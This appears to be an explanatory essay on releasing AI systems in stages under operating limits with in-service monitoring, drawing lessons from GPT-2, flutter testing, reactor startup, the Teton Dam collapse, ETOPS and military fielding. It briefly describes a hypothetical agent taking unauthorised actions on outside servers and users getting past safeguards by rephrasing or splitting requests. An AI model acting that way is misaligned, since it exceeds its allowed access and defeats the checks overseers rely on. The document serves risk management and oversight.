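# Releasing new AI systems in stages, under operating limits and with monitoring in service

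## What a staged, limited release is

In a staged release, a developer brings a new AI system into use in steps. The developer first lets a few customers use the system, or lets everyone use a restricted version, and monitors the results. It then loosens the restrictions if the results are good, and tightens them or withdraws the system if they are bad. Test pilots and reactor engineers used this approach long before AI developers did.

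Staged release is fairly new among AI developers, and their written commitments to it are patchy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, summarises the safety frameworks of twelve developers and mentions staging for only two. G42 of Abu Dhabi prescribes phased rollouts at the third of its four risk levels. Naver of South Korea either limits a system with an identified risk to authorised users or withholds it. The summary is brief, and other companies may well stage their releases without being listed as doing so. European guidance is more explicit. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025, lists staged access among its examples of safety measures, with vetted users first and wider access as monitoring results come in.

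### The operating envelope

The *operating envelope* is the set of conditions in which a system may run. For an AI system, these cover who may use it and for which tasks, which tools it can use (such as a web browser or a company's email), how long it may work before a person has to approve a step, how many tasks it may handle in a day, and in which countries or on which networks it may run. A developer can change one condition without changing the others, for example by admitting a hundred new customers while still denying the system access to email.

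A *limited release* is a stage in which the developer admits only selected users or switches on only selected functions. In a *general release*, any customer or member of the public can use the system. Both usually come after *internal deployment*, in which the developer's own staff use the new system. Internal deployment also counts as a stage, because a system on the developer's network with an internet connection can already do harm.

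As a running example, suppose a developer has built an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on a customer's computers with little supervision. The developer first releases it to 20 organisations, which together run 40,000 tasks a day for 13 days, or 520,000 tasks in total. General release would mean 10 million tasks a day, 250 times the trial's daily volume. The developer tolerates at most one *serious event* per million tasks. A serious event is an outcome in use that the release criteria list as unacceptable. In this example, it is an unauthorised action on an outside system, such as logging in to a server that nobody asked the agent to touch.

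The 520,000 tasks are the *exposure*, the amount of use that the evidence comes from. For a reactor the equivalent measure would be hours, and for a car it would be miles. At the volume of general release, customers would complete that many tasks in about 75 minutes.

The developer in the example is unusual in having a numerical tolerance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers' frameworks typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds, which aviation and nuclear power use.

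### The cycle

The cycle begins when the developer sets the first limits and writes down, before anyone outside uses the system, what would justify widening them and what would require pulling back. Many developers also prepare a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument covers only that use, so showing that the agent is safe enough for 20 organisations at 40,000 tasks a day does not establish that it is safe enough for everybody. Signatories to the Code of Practice prepare a similar document, in which they justify why they consider the risks acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

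Next the developer releases the system and begins *in-service monitoring*, which means collecting evidence from real use and acting on it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes its purpose as comparing real outcomes with the earlier risk analysis and spotting new risks. The evidence comes from records of how customers connect to and use the model, from the applications built on it, and from reports of incidents and their effects. None of these sources captures everything. The *detection rate* is the share of serious events that monitoring catches, and if it is low or unknown, a trial with no alarms gives little evidence of safety.

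The *gate* is the decision point between two stages, and its criteria are fixed beforehand. The *release authority* is the person or body entitled to permit the next stage. It can choose *relaxation*, which widens the envelope, or hold and gather more exposure under the same limits. It can also choose *tightening*, which narrows the envelope and at the extreme withdraws the system. The criteria are written early because, after a period without incidents and with customers waiting, everybody involved has a motive to read the evidence generously. Tightening should not have to wait for a scheduled gate. Under the Code, a signatory that no longer finds the risks acceptable restricts, withdraws or recalls the model as necessary, adds safeguards, and then repeats the risk assessment before going ahead.

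The cycle starts again with a larger envelope after a relaxation, and also when the system changes, since the earlier evidence came from a different system. *Re-clearance* is the new decision that a changed or replaced system requires. The Code's grounds for reopening a justification are a fair guide to what counts as a change: further training, access to additional tools, a shift in how people use the model, a serious incident, or a near miss, including one with a similar model. A developer that deliberately changes the model has to finish the new assessment before customers get the new version.

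Some definitions of staged release don't include a gate. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes the method as releasing a system in stages over a predetermined amount of time, using the intervals to research harms and monitor malicious users. It adds that there is no standard interval and that serious research of this kind takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A timetable is better than nothing, but the time can pass without anyone learning anything. In the running example, the thirteen days matter only because it takes that long to accumulate 520,000 tasks.

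### Why testing beforehand cannot replace it

Even if a developer tests the agent thoroughly before releasing it to everyone, the tests can miss rare failures. If the agent does something seriously wrong once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a one per cent chance of showing it. At 10 million tasks a day, the same failure would happen about ten times a day. Bigger tests help, but they are expensive, and the tasks testers make up differ from those customers bring.

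Testers look for the failures they have thought of, and more testing of the same kind does not solve that problem. Customers give the agent jobs that the developer never imagined and connect it to software that it has never seen. Solaiman observes that people are still discovering new uses and misuses of generative systems, and that some effects may be undetectable before deployment. Testers can also fail to draw out what a model can do, which is one reason the Code tells signatories to keep a safety margin. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited staff use of a long-running model exposed failures that existing tests had missed, and that the company paused access and built new tests and monitoring before restoring limited use. This is the developer's own account, but a company has little to gain by inventing a gap in its tests.

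Some users probe for weaknesses on purpose, and unlike a fixed test set, they can try again after a refusal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes users getting harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. It finds that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than before, but still at a relatively high rate. A limited release to twenty organisations that the developer chose and knows will include few attackers, if any, so a trial without problems is weak evidence about what strangers will do. The developer has to get better evidence in other ways, such as hiring people to attack the system or admitting small numbers of less familiar users.

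A developer that plans a careful rollout still needs to test the model first. Otherwise, a failure that it could have found and fixed in testing may harm its first customers or other people outside the company. The Code therefore calls for a full risk assessment before the model reaches the market and monitoring afterward.

### Limits on access, limits on function, and delay

People often use "staged release" for three different things: restricting who gets a system, restricting what it may do, and delaying its release.

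An access limit restricts who can use a system. Solaiman calls this gating, and it is meant to block high-risk or out-of-scope uses by selecting users. Gating works best when the developer runs the system on its own servers, because the developer can then revoke a user's access. It can still fail, because users share passwords and screens, and those who have the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) can send them to others. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and release the weights afterwards, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began.

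A limit on function applies to whoever is using the system. The developer may filter requests and answers, train the model to refuse certain jobs, or withhold a tool. The Code lists filtering and trained refusals separately from staged access, which makes sense because they fail in different ways. If an access limit fails, the wrong person gets the whole system, whereas someone who beats a filter can publish the method, which may then work for every user at once. In the running example, the developer could give 20 organisations the complete agent, give everybody an agent that can read files but not change them, or give 20 organisations the read-only agent and relax one limit at a time. These options carry quite different risks, though all three could be described as a careful rollout.

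Delay is simpler. Nobody outside the developer uses the system until it is released. Delay can be worthwhile because it gives the developer time to repair faults and others time to prepare defences. But without outside use, the developer can learn more about the system only through research. Waiting six months and then releasing the system to everyone at once is not a staged release.

### GPT-2

The best-known early staged release in AI combined all of these. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, but published only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI worried that a flexible text generator would be easy to misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of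 Language Models* (2019), its report, explains that staging left time between releases to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

OpenAI staged the GPT-2 release by capability, using model size as a proxy. Anyone could download each version once it was out, so there was no limit on users or uses and no way to take it back. The largest model was in effect delayed, except for four research organisations that examined it early under partnerships. Those partnerships are the part of the release that most resembles a limited release in the sense used here.

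Halfway through, in August, OpenAI said it planned to publish the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. This was nearly a gate, but OpenAI did not say how bad the findings would have to be, and the evidence was mixed. Research from Cornell University had found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from the New York Times, and OpenAI said results like these made it more cautious. It also estimated that a working detector of machine-written text would need to be right 99.9 to 99.99 per cent of the time, while existing methods had accuracy in the low to mid-nineties.

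In November OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model. It reported that readers in a further Cornell survey had given the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, hardly above the 6.72 for the version already in circulation, and it took the small difference as a reason to release. It went ahead although its own detector caught only about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which it considered too low for use on its own, and although researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far and that it was releasing the model partly to help others study detection.

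That last finding deserves some caution, because a downloaded model sends no records back to its developer. OpenAI could mostly look for misuse that people discussed or left traces of in public, and it acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. The detection rate was therefore unknown. It is also unclear how much protection the wait still gave by the end. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and said that it was completing the plan so that the field would have a test case of a full staged release.

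It had some success as a precedent. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, working with the University of Washington, took similar approaches with their own language models. Oren Etzioni, the Allen Institute's chief executive, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention to design a gradual release but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, argued that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that someone had to create them where none existed.

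OpenAI used a different method for its next model, GPT-3. It kept the model on servers it controlled and offered access through a programming interface. Solaiman found that closed or limited access to language models became more common after GPT-2. She points out that this kind of access lets the developer track activity, cap how much each user does, and cut a user off.

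## How aircraft, reactors and dams are brought into service

Older fields of engineering have many historical examples of the kind Jack Clark wanted for AI. Test pilots, reactor operators and dam builders bring a new machine or structure to full load in steps, and airlines won permission to fly twin-engine aircraft far from any airport in much the same way. Regulators and investigators have described these practices in detail, including at the Teton Dam in Idaho, which collapsed about ten weeks after engineers relaxed a limit.

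### Flight envelope expansion

An aircraft's *flight envelope* is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads in which pilots may fly it. The test team for a new aircraft starts with a small envelope, in the conditions where they trust their calculations most, and enlarges the envelope over many flights. Tests for flutter show how the team chooses each step.

Every wing vibrates when a gust hits it. At low speed the vibration dies away, at a rate engineers call the damping. As the aircraft flies faster, the moving air can start to add energy to the vibration instead of removing it. Once the damping falls to zero, the vibration grows by itself. This is called flutter, and it often breaks the structure. Fast aircraft are the most prone to it, but *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) mentions cases on home-built aircraft at 55 miles per hour.

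In the early years of aviation, pilots tested a new aircraft by flying it to its maximum speed and hoping that it held together. In Germany in 1935, Von Schlippe introduced a safer method. He shook the aircraft at its resonant frequencies with a rotating off-centre weight, measured how far the structure moved, and repeated the test at higher speeds. Damping weakens as an aircraft nears its flutter speed, so the same push moves the structure much further. He could therefore estimate the flutter speed from flights below it.

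The modern procedure has the same logic. Before the test flights, engineers calculate the aircraft's behaviour, and often check the calculations with wind-tunnel models and by vibrating the real aircraft on the ground. At each test speed in flight, the crew or an onboard device shakes the structure, sensors radio the response to the ground, and a computer estimates the frequency and damping of the vibrations. Engineers plot the damping against speed and extend the trend to predict the damping at the next test speed. The test director, who is in contact with the aircraft, uses this information to decide whether to continue. If the damping at the new speed is lower than predicted, the team has a reason to stop even if the aircraft is flying normally, because it can no longer trust its prediction for the next speed.

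Kehoe still calls flutter testing hazardous. The crew has to fly close to the flutter speed before the signs appear, the damping trend does not extrapolate accurately, and an aircraft can go from stable to unstable with a speed increase of only a few knots. *Flight flutter testing using pulse techniques* describes one case in which extrapolation correctly predicted flutter and another in which no valid extrapolation was possible. NASA has worked on better predictions. Tech Briefs describes its "flutterometer", which estimates at the current test point how large an increase the team can safely consider next, and a related method that corrects the aircraft model with flight data during the test.

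A test flight without flutter is also good evidence only if the crew shook the aircraft hard enough to provoke it. In 1986 a test crew shook a Transavia PL12/T-400 with control movements and ordinary turbulence, and saw no flutter. On a later flight, rough weather shook the aircraft harder, and the rudder and tail boom oscillated violently. In a 1950s test, sharp rudder movements produced no flutter in a tail fin, but small rockets set it off at a speed 5 knots lower. Kehoe also links poor shaking and measuring equipment to the loss of a Junkers Ju 90, which fluttered and crashed in 1938 while its crew was using Von Schlippe's method.

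Engineers can sometimes move a limit. Grauer, Reich and colleagues (2023) report that NASA flew its X-56A research aircraft beyond its flutter speed by using active controls to suppress the vibration. Above that speed, the aircraft is safe only while the control system works, so a working control system becomes a condition of the flight envelope.

### Reactor power ascension

A reactor's operators can test its pumps, valves and backup generators before they load any fuel, but some other tests have to wait. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) gives examples, such as closing the main steam valves at high flow or suddenly disconnecting the turbine from its full electrical load. The Commission therefore divides the test programme into preoperational tests, before fuel loading, and startup tests, during and after it. Startup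 testing proceeds from fuel loading to initial criticality, when the chain reaction first sustains itself, then to low power, and finally to *power ascension*, the climb to full output.

During power ascension, operators raise the reactor to a set power level, or plateau, and keep it there while they run the tests for that level. Common plateaus are about 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of full power. A *hold point* between two plateaus is a gate in the sense used earlier, because the operators may not raise the power until the responsible people have accepted the results.

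The NRC wants the programme to test the equipment, validate the analytical models as far as practical, and check the assumptions engineers used to predict how the plant would respond to disturbances and accidents. A pump might run well but deliver a different flow from the one in the model, and the engineers would need to understand the difference before they relied on the model at higher power. The programme also trains the staff and lets them try out the operating and emergency procedures.

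Starting at low power limits the damage from a mistake. As a reactor generates power, it accumulates radioactive fission products, the remains of split atoms. The NRC points out that design and construction faults are easier to fix if they appear before the reactor has produced much power. It also asks operators to arrange the startup tests so that the plant's safety never depends entirely on untested equipment. For instance, they would have to show that the control rods work at low power before relying on them at high power.

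For nuclear plants, US regulations require written test procedures that incorporate the acceptance limits in the design documents. The operator runs the tests and evaluates the results, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks a sample. For the AP1000, the reactor design used at Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, NRC inspectors review the procedures for at least four startup tests. They check whether the plant's management and, where the licence documents require it, a safety review committee have approved the procedures, and whether the operator is comparing results with the acceptance criteria. The NRC accepts lighter testing of equipment whose failure would matter less.

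More time at each plateau is not always safer. The NRC wants operators to complete power ascension in an "orderly and expeditious manner", because a long delay may indicate poor operation, poor maintenance or a basic design problem. If the owner of an established plant later applies to run it above its original power limit, the agency reviews a new set of ascension tests under its *Generic Guidelines for Extended Power Uprate Testing Programs*, so years of good operation at the old limit are not enough on their own to qualify the plant for the new one.

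### Filling a reservoir for the first time

Engineers can't test a dam under load until there is water behind it, so the first filling of the reservoir is also the first full test. The pressure on the dam and on the rock at either end rises with the water, and some water always seeps through. Engineers may limit how far the reservoir rises each day, and may hold it at chosen levels while they read the instruments. These typically include piezometers to measure water pressure inside the dam and its foundation, weirs to measure seepage flow, and surface markers to show whether the dam has moved.

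Filling a reservoir slowly gives engineers time to notice a problem and lower the water. They can lower it only if the dam has working outlets that can release water faster than the river brings it in. Without them, the river's flow determines how fast the reservoir fills, and the engineers cannot enforce their limit on the filling rate.

After the Teton disaster, the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that none of the agencies it visited had formal criteria for how fast to fill a reservoir. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that built Teton, had an unwritten rule of thumb of one foot a day, which it applied when designers thought it important to test the dam and its abutments (the ground that supports it at each end). The Army Corps of Engineers often set no limit, because it designed its dams to withstand any filling rate. Its officials said, however, that they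 would stop filling if the instruments indicated a problem.

### Teton Dam

Teton was a 305-foot earth dam on a river in eastern Idaho. In October 1971 its designers issued instructions for the first filling. The reservoir could rise freely to 5,200 feet above sea level, and after that by no more than one foot a day. The dam had a main outlet and a smaller auxiliary one. The designers expected the main outlet to be ready by 1 May 1976, because from then on the river would bring in more than the 850 cubic feet per second that the auxiliary outlet could release.

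The Bureau departed from this plan before the dam was finished. According to the GAO, engineers agreed in late 1974 or early 1975 to start filling in October 1975, without waiting for the main outlet. A contractor needed water to test the power station's turbines in May 1976, and the Bureau wanted to avoid a claim for delay.

On 3 March 1976 the engineer in charge at the site, R. R. Robison, asked for permission to fill the reservoir faster than one foot a day. Faster filling would allow turbine tests at higher pressure, power generation that year and public recreation by the summer of 1977. He added that if the river ran high before the main outlet was ready, he could not keep to the limit anyway. On 23 March the Bureau's design director raised the limit to two feet a day. He said that groundwater near the dam was rising as predicted, and that a network of 19 observation wells would give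 advance warning of anything unusual.

The wells were a poor basis for that confidence. The independent panel that investigated the collapse found that the Bureau had not placed them to monitor the dam, and called their value for monitoring its safety "incidental and minimal" (Chadwick, Casagrande and colleagues, 1976, *Failure of Teton Dam*). The Bureau had fitted no instruments to detect seepage inside the dam. The head of its earth dams section later told the GAO that the designers had little choice about relaxing the filling rate, because meltwater from the heavy snow in the mountains would exceed the capacity of the auxiliary outlet.

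The reservoir soon exceeded the new limit too, rising by more than two feet a day on three days in April. It was still below 5,200 feet then, and the original instructions set no limit below that level. From 11 May until the collapse it rose by an average of 3.0 feet a day, with a maximum of 4.3 feet on 18 May. The panel recorded no relaxation beyond two feet a day, although in some retellings the Bureau authorised four. The panel wrote that, with the main outlet still closed, there was "virtual non-control" of the filling rate.

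By 14 May the main outlet was nearly complete. Painters were still coating the inside of its tunnel, which would have taken six to eight hours to clear for use. Robison told the Bureau's engineering centre in Denver that the painting would last until 10 June and that interrupting it would lead to a claim from the contractor. The centre's reply, dated 4 June and still in the post when the dam failed, was that he could leave the outlet closed unless problems developed.

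Between 13 May and 1 June the reservoir rose 50 feet, but the water in wells on the right side of the dam rose between 70 and 151 feet. Robison expected rapid rises and was not alarmed, and nobody had told his staff what reading should prompt a call to the designers. The site sent its readings to Denver once a month, and this batch arrived the day after the collapse. The designers told the GAO that if they had seen the readings earlier, they would probably have looked into the seepage, which could have led them to open the main outlet.

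At about 7 a.m. on 5 June, staff arriving at the site saw muddy water coming out near the base of the dam. The dam collapsed just before noon. The panel attributed 14 deaths to the failure, while a later account, *Teton Dam (Idaho, 1976)*, gives 11. The damage came to about $400 million.

The panel concluded that water had eroded the dam from the inside. The builders had packed easily eroded silt into a trench against heavily cracked rock. The designers had relied on cement injected into the rock to keep water away from the silt, and had provided too little protection in case some got through. The panel judged that the faster filling had not materially affected these conditions, and that with slower filling "a similar failure would have occurred at some later date".

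The panel left open the possibility that with slower filling and pressure gauges in the right place, the engineers might have seen the warning signs while the erosion was still weak, and had time to lower the water and investigate. If the reservoir had risen by only one foot a day after passing 5,200 feet, it would have stood at 5,244 feet on 5 June instead of 5,301.7. The panel thought it equally possible that slower filling would only have postponed the collapse. Filling quickly left the Bureau less time, but more time would have helped only if it had also had the gauges and a working outlet.

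The Bureau defended itself by citing its record at other dams. Its design director, H. G. Arthur, told Congress that it had raised the initial filling rate 36 times, that in eight of those cases the water had risen faster than it ever did at Teton, and that the increases had caused no problems. The Bureau had also omitted pressure instruments at Teton because dams of similar material had performed well. But the head of its earth dams section considered Teton one of the most permeable sites the Bureau had ever built on, so the other dams were a weak guide to how it would perform.

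In 1965 the Bureau's Fontenelle Dam in Wyoming, which like Teton stood on cracked rock and had no seepage instruments inside, sprang a large leak during an unusually fast first filling. Engineers saved it because its main outlet could release 17,000 cubic feet of water per second, five times the capacity of Teton's. Two years later the Bureau's chief engineer wrote that Fontenelle showed the need for "slow, controlled filling" where the foundation was known to be poor. The Bureau did not apply that lesson at Teton, the GAO found. The GAO recommended that builders finish the outlets and install every instrument before filling starts and, where practical, give site staff expected ranges for the readings.

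### Longer flights on two engines

A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but its crew then has to land before the other one fails. US rules once kept such aircraft within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, measured at their one-engine speed. In 1985 the US Federal Aviation Administration began to let airlines fly certain twin-engine aircraft farther out, under a programme known as ETOPS that the FAA (2003) says it "carefully controlled and monitored". The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) wrote the programme into regulation. According to FAA guidance (2008), the special requirements still begin at 60 minutes from an adequate airport for twins, and at 180 minutes for passenger aircraft with more engines.

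The regulator's main measure is how often engines shut down in flight, averaged over the latest 12 months across the world fleet of one type of aircraft with one type of engine. The current FAA standard for approval based on service experience also requires at least 250,000 engine-hours.

The table gives the shutdown limits. The last column multiplies each limit by the longest diversion to give the chance that the second engine also stops before the aircraft can land, assuming that the two failures are independent.

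| Longest permitted diversion | Shutdown limit per 1,000 engine-hours | Engine-hours per shutdown at the limit | Chance of losing the second engine on the longest diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes, at first approval | 0.05 | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 120 minutes, after required fixes | 0.02 | 50,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 | 1 in 16,700 |
| Over 180 minutes (240 as an example) | 0.01 | 100,000 | 1 in 25,000 |

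An aircraft approved for 240-minute diversions may have to fly on one engine for twice as long as one approved for 120 minutes. Its engines must be twice as reliable as those of the 120-minute aircraft after the required fixes, so the risk of the second engine failing during a diversion is the same. From 120 to 180 minutes, the limit stays at 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, so the risk rises by half. The regulator also applies this limit to diversions of up to 207 minutes in the North Pacific, which is an example of widening operating limits in one region only.

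These limits continue to apply after approval. The FAA describes them as rates "to be maintained", and the 120-minute limit becomes stricter once every airline has made the required corrections to the aircraft and its maintenance, so a fleet that was good enough to start the programme may later fail to qualify for it.

The calculation leaves out causes that could stop both engines on the same flight, such as contaminated fuel or the same maintenance mistake on each. These could make the true risk much higher than the table indicates. The shutdown rate doesn't measure how often this could happen, so the regulator needs other safeguards against shared causes.

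The measure also works well because engine shutdowns are rarely disasters and happen often enough to count. Defense Daily calculated that at the strictest limit, an airline flying eight-hour routes would have one shutdown about every 6,200 flights. A fleet exactly at the 0.02 limit would have about five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours. Regulators can therefore learn from shutdowns without waiting for an aircraft to lose both engines over an ocean. The AI developer in the running example has a harder job, because at its tolerance of one serious event per million tasks, it would expect only about half an event in its 520,000-task trial.

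Manufacturers can also seek approval before an aircraft has built up this record, through a route known as Early ETOPS. The FAA then requires the engine's design process to eliminate causes of shutdowns and power loss known from the manufacturer's earlier models, including maintenance errors that the design makes likely. For the Boeing 777, the FAA originally required a demonstration of 1,000 flight cycles, according to its *Special Conditions* (2003), which proposed changing the test. A manufacturer on the usual route can replace some of the 250,000 hours with experience from another aircraft, but the FAA requires the new aircraft to supply a significant part of the total. The Bureau of Reclamation gave much more weight to the record of its other dams than the FAA gives to experience from other aircraft.

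### What the procedures have in common

In each case, engineers have a model that predicts what will happen at the next step. Flutter specialists extend a damping curve to a slightly higher speed, reactor engineers calculate how the plant will behave at the next plateau, and dam designers calculate stresses and seepage at higher water levels. The ETOPS model is much cruder, but it relates a longer diversion to a shutdown rate that airlines can measure. The models can be wrong, as Teton's designers were about leakage, and engineers go in steps to find such errors while the load is still modest. The predictive model is probably the hardest part for an AI developer to copy.

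It is also good practice to have monitoring in place before the step that relies on it. Crews testing an aircraft for flutter fly with their sensors already working, and the FAA has engine shutdown records from the whole fleet before it approves a longer diversion time. At Teton, the Bureau planned to measure seepage below the dam but had not built the weirs to do so when the dam failed.

The criteria for stopping vary more. ETOPS has numerical limits, and reactor operators have acceptance limits for each test. A flutter test director can use the damping trend but still has to judge whether the next speed is safe. Teton's designers specified a filling rate and gave a general instruction to report unusual developments, but did not tell the site staff what reading would count as unusual. A decision to stop is useful only if there is a safe way to carry it out. A test pilot can slow down and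 a reactor operator can insert the control rods, but at Teton on the morning of 5 June, staff needed at least six hours to open the main outlet and had about five.

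## How armed forces field equipment under restrictions

Armed forces often put equipment into service before it is finished. Civil regulators can usually keep an aircraft or a reactor out of service until it passes its tests, but a commander may decide that flying troops in a partly tested helicopter is safer than sending them by road. The American and British armed forces therefore have formal procedures for using equipment early, under written limits.

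### The procedures

Production in a large American weapons programme normally begins with *low-rate initial production*. The senior official who approves the programme's main stages, called the milestone decision authority, allows the manufacturer to build a small number of units. Testers need some of them, and building them prepares the factory for larger orders. If the Pentagon plans to build more than 10 per cent of the total at this stage, it must tell Congress why. Full-rate production requires a second decision, before which military crews must test the system in realistic conditions and the Pentagon's director of operational testing must report the results to Congress.

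The service that will use a system declares *initial operational capability* when a first unit has enough equipment, trained people and spares to carry out a defined mission. It declares *full operational capability* when all the planned units do. Neither declaration lifts any restriction. The service sets its own criteria, and it can declare a squadron ready while the aircraft still has flight limits and unfinished tests.

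The US Army uses *materiel release* to confirm that equipment is safe, suitable and supportable before soldiers receive it. If units need equipment that does not yet meet all these criteria, the Army can give it a *conditional materiel release*. The developer writes a "get-well plan" that sets out how and when it will correct each shortcoming. Until then, soldiers use the equipment under stated conditions. Once the developer has carried out the plan, the release authority can convert the conditional release into a full one.

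The U.S. Army has also used temporary releases. Under a 2002 memorandum, the developer, the testers and the command receiving the equipment reviewed the release after a year. They could return the equipment to the developer's control, move it to a full or conditional release, or extend the temporary release. The release authority could grant at most two one-year extensions, and only if the developer had updated the get-well plan.

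In July 2026 the Army gave release decisions to portfolio acquisition executives, the officials who are also responsible for delivering the equipment (McCallum, 2026, *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery*). Each programme now picks the requirements that apply to it from a library. Previously, it had to argue for removing items from a fixed list. McCallum does not say whether conditional release remains a separate category.

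In Britain, a military aircraft operates under a *Release to Service*, a document that defines the aircraft's configuration and limitations. The Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory Article (RA) 1300* (2014) sets the rules for it. The official responsible for the airworthiness of the aircraft type makes an evidence-based recommendation, and a separate Release To Service Authority in the Royal Navy, Army or RAF issues and amends the document. In a 2025 draft of the rule, the Military Aviation Authority proposed that any limitation in its own certificate should appear in the release exactly as written. The system also allows permissions labelled "Clearances with Limited Evidence", so crews can see how much testing supports them.

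| Procedure | Who signs | What is restricted | What lifts the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rate initial production (US) | Milestone decision authority | The number of units built | Realistic testing, a report to Congress and a full-rate decision |
| Initial and full operational capability | The service that will use the system | Nothing directly | Not applicable: full capability means that all planned units are equipped |
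| Conditional materiel release (US Army) | Since July 2026, the portfolio acquisition executive for all materiel releases | Use, under conditions tied to known shortcomings | Completion of the get-well plan and conversion to full release |
| Release to Service (UK) | Release To Service Authority | The aircraft's configuration and flying limits, such as weight and weather | New evidence and an amended release |

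### The F-35

Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter is a well-known case of production starting before testing was finished. The Pentagon ordered the first production aircraft in 2007. The Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready in July 2015, with ten aircraft and interim software, and the Air Force followed in August 2016. Developmental flight testing, in which engineers check that an aircraft performs as designed, continued until April 2018.

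Pilots flew early F-35s under tight limits. They had to stay 25 nautical miles from lightning because the system that fills the fuel tanks with inert gas did not protect the tanks well enough against explosion. In 2020 the programme office told F-35A pilots to avoid lightning again, after inspectors found damaged tubes in the same system.

In June 2014 an F-35A's engine caught fire as the aircraft prepared to take off from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The Pentagon grounded the fleet on 3 July and let it fly again twelve days later under restrictions. Pilots could not exceed 0.9 times the speed of sound or pull more than 3 g, and mechanics had to inspect the engine after every three hours of flight. Investigators found that fan blades had rubbed too hard against a seal, and the manufacturer, Pratt & Whitney, modified the engines to prevent this. The restrictions were close to ideal because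 the engineers knew what they were guarding against and what repair would make the limits unnecessary.

Other faults were more expensive, because Lockheed had built them into many aircraft before testers found them. The GAO reported in 2013 that the Pentagon planned to buy 289 aircraft for $57.8 billion before developmental flight tests ended, and expected to spend about $1.7 billion on correcting aircraft from the first ten production lots. The two figures do not cover exactly the same aircraft, but they suggest that rework added about 3 per cent to the purchase price. That estimate excludes the time aircraft spent in workshops and the limits on what they could do before they were repaired. In 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, had called it "acquisition malpractice" to start production so early.

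The cap on F-35 production did not limit output for long. Military crews began formal operational testing in December 2018 and finished only in 2023, largely because a simulator they needed was years late. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024. By then Lockheed had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft under contracts for "low-rate" production, including more than 140 in each of 2021 and 2022.

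The Pentagon was stricter about a later upgrade to the F-35's computers. In July 2023 it stopped accepting new jets because the upgrade's software was not ready. A year later it began accepting them again, at first for training only. It withheld about $5 million of the price of each aircraft until Lockheed could deliver the combat capability, which gave Lockheed a financial reason to finish the work that a flight restriction alone would not have given.

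### The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an aeroplane. One crashed near Tucson, Arizona, in April 2000, during the aircraft's test period, and killed 19 Marines. An expert panel's review in 2001 led to the redesign of important systems, and the Marine Corps declared initial operational capability in 2007. The Congressional Research Service counts 65 deaths in V-22 mishaps up to July 2025, 30 before that declaration and 35 after it.

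Eight of those people died on 29 November 2023, when an Air Force V-22 crashed. Investigators attributed the crash to the failure of the left-hand proprotor gearbox, which transmits power to the rotor, according to Military Times' *Marine Corps MV-22 Osprey suffers engine fire during Air Force training exercise* (2026). The military grounded all its Ospreys on 6 December. On 8 March 2024 Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which decides whether the aircraft is fit to fly, lifted the grounding and imposed new limits. The decision drew criticism because the accident investigation was still under way, according to NewsNation's *V-22 Osprey fleet cleared to fly after monthslong investigation*.

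The main limit required an Osprey to stay within 30 minutes of a suitable airfield, much like the diversion limits for twin-engine airliners. This lets a crew land sooner after a gearbox warning, but it doesn't prevent the gearbox from failing. The limit is an inconvenience for most Marine and Air Force flights over land. The Navy, however, bought its version to carry people and supplies to aircraft carriers far out at sea, and Breaking Defense concluded that the aircraft effectively could not do this under the limit.

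NAVAIR refined the limits in December 2024. It ordered mechanics to check how many hours each gearbox had flown, and it allowed aircraft whose gearboxes had reached a set number of hours to resume flying under the March rules (U.S. Navy, *NAVAIR Issues V-22 Bulletin and Interim Flight Clearance*, 2024). NAVAIR probably set a minimum because impurities in the steel can make a gear fail early in its life, so a gearbox that has already run for many hours is less likely to contain a serious flaw.

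In December 2025 NAVAIR published a review that found the V-22 airworthy "under established controls" and made 32 recommendations. But the services had been slow to act on many warnings from everyday use. ExecutiveGov reports that the review blamed the build-up of risk partly on people not following airworthiness procedures and on slow fixes. The Air Current reports that the programme had 12 unresolved risks in one category of potentially catastrophic failures. Six of them had already occurred in flight, in 74 separate events, three of which had catastrophic outcomes.

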